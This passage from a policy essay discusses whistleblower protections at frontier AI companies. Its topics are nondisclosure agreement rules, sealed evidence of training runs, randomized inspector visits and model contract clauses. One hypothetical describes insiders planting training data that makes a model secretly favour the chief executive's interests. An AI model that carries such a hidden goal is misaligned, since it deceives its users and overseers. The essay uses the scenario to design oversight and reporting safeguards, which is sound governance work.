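Sayidali and colleagues support the bill, and Koch runs an organization that helps AI whistleblowers. They mainly criticize the bill for helping people only after they have spoken. It would stop a company from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against a whistleblower, but the company could still make every employee sign one. They prefer the approach of the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose Rule 21F-17 prohibits imposing a silencing agreement, whether or not it silences anyone. The commission brought a record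 number of cases under this rule in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

This criticism applies to PS-6, because staff would see the restrictions every time they signed and might never hear of the law that overrides them. A penalty for the wording itself would give the company's lawyers a reason to fix it beforehand. The penalty would not solve everything, since financial companies still write such agreements.

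The article also objects that the bills omit unpaid outside testers, whose access a company can revoke, and don't clearly forbid taking away a whistleblower's equity. Employees of private companies often depend on their employer for a chance to sell shares, so leaders could punish a critic without firing them. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence in the bill would settle this.

LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a rival's weights and research ideas by hiring its staff, and published details of a dangerous capability could help foreign powers reproduce it. It recommends a formal government channel that can handle sensitive reports securely. This is a sensible default, but it would be a poor choice as the only channel, because the government receiving complaints about a company's leaders might be helping them seize power.

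### When the evidence can't leave the room

Suppose an engineer in a Red Zone finds training examples that teach a model to secretly favour the chief executive's interests. The network has no outside connection, phones are banned, and a colleague is always present. Copying the files out would break the same rules as theft and give the company a genuine reason to fire the engineer. A general exception for people with good motives wouldn't work, because a spy could claim it too.

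The engineer could tell a regulator what the files contained. This testimony needs no help from the company, which makes it the hardest method for leaders to block. US law also gives it some protection. LawAI explains that since 2016, people have been immune from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

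An engineer's testimony by itself is easy to deny. The engineer may have misread the data or forgotten the name of the file, and someone may have deleted the file by the time a regulator asks for it.

The company could prevent this by preserving evidence under seal. Whenever a training run started, software inside the facility would save an encrypted copy of the data, the code and the approvals. Nobody could delete the copy before a fixed date, and opening it would take several key holders, most of them from outside management. The engineer wouldn't have to press a button in front of a colleague, because the software would seal every run. A spy would gain little, since the copy would never leave the building and the spy couldn't open it.

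As with a tamper-evident log, the software would also send an outside body a short code calculated from each day's sealed records. The code would reveal any later change to those records. A common type is 32 bytes long, so it would fit within even a very strict bandwidth limit. The code can't restore a deleted file, however, so the storage has to resist deletion.

The cost seems manageable. As an illustration, suppose a company seals 20 terabytes of new material a day. Over a year that comes to

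20 × 365 = 7,300 terabytes.

At an assumed $100 per terabyte, storage would cost $730,000, which is less than 1 percent of GPT-4's reported training cost. A company that changed its data more often would pay more, though it would not need to store identical files twice. Sealing also misses anything that leaders keep out of the official systems.

Someone still has to open the seal and understand the contents. A cleared outside recipient, such as a government inspector, could do this inside the Red Zone and leave with a finding about the abuse but no technical details. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence research institute RUSI, addresses the related problem of letting outside evaluators examine models securely.

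The SL5 draft's rules on Red Zones would give the company considerable control over an inspector, because the company grants clearance and logs whatever an escorted visitor does. Leaders could delay clearance, or read the log to find out which files interested the inspector. An outside agency should therefore decide on clearance, and the company should agree in advance to admit the inspector at short notice.

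A visit could also reveal that somebody had made a report. If the inspector came only after reports, leaders would know at once. If the inspector made 20 routine visits a year and one extra visit after a report, and all 21 looked alike, the chance that any particular visit followed the report would be

1 ÷ 21 ≈ 5 percent.

The inspector would have to examine some unrelated files each time, because going straight to one dataset would expose the engineer. The inspector would also be one more person a foreign intelligence service could recruit, which is a good reason to keep the number of recipients small.

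The three methods work best together. The inspector learns from the engineer's testimony which training run to look at, then uses the sealed copy to find out whether the engineer was right. If a company can't set up all three at once, it should start with the sealed copy, because it can appoint an inspector later but can't recover deleted evidence.

### Clauses that keep reporting lawful

US law already requires the secrecy agreements of federal employees to include an exception for reporting wrongdoing. Under the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, an agency may not enforce a nondisclosure agreement unless it includes a prescribed statement that the agreement doesn't override existing rights to communicate with Congress, or to report wrongdoing to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation. Such wrongdoing includes violations of law,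 "an abuse of authority" and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The rules on classified information still apply.

An AI company could not simply copy the statement. It preserves rights that federal employees have under other laws, and private employees have far fewer. The company would have to grant the permission itself, with clauses such as these:

1. Nothing the employee has signed, or signs later, prevents a confidential report to a named list of recipients. The list includes the relevant state and federal authorities, Congress, a board committee, the cleared inspector and the employee's own lawyer.
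2. The permission covers violations of law, abuses of authority, and substantial and specific dangers. The employee needs a reasonable belief, and doesn't lose protection by being wrong.
3. The employee may describe confidential information from memory as far as the report requires, but may not remove files, weights or keys.
4. Duties to report contacts, travel and outside work to the company don't apply to dealings with the named recipients.
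5. The company may not respond to a report by dismissing the employee, lowering their sensitivity level, suspending their access or taking away equity. If it takes any of these steps for another reason within a year of a report it knows about, the board committee reviews the decision.
6. These protections continue after the employee leaves, and exit papers can't narrow them.

The fourth clause creates the most obvious opening for a spy, who might describe a meeting with a handler as a meeting with a regulator. Naming the recipients limits this, because investigators who already have other evidence could, with approval, ask the named office whether the meeting took place. The office should answer only if the employee has never contacted it or has agreed to let it answer.

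Journalists are harder to include on the list. The company has a fair reason to forbid employees from giving them research methods or details of a dangerous capability, since publication would reach every foreign intelligence service. It has a much weaker reason to forbid employees from saying publicly that leaders ignored a safety rule or misled a regulator. The agreement could permit such statements if they reveal no protected technical information. Employees could then still raise the alarm if the offices on the list were themselves involved in the misconduct.
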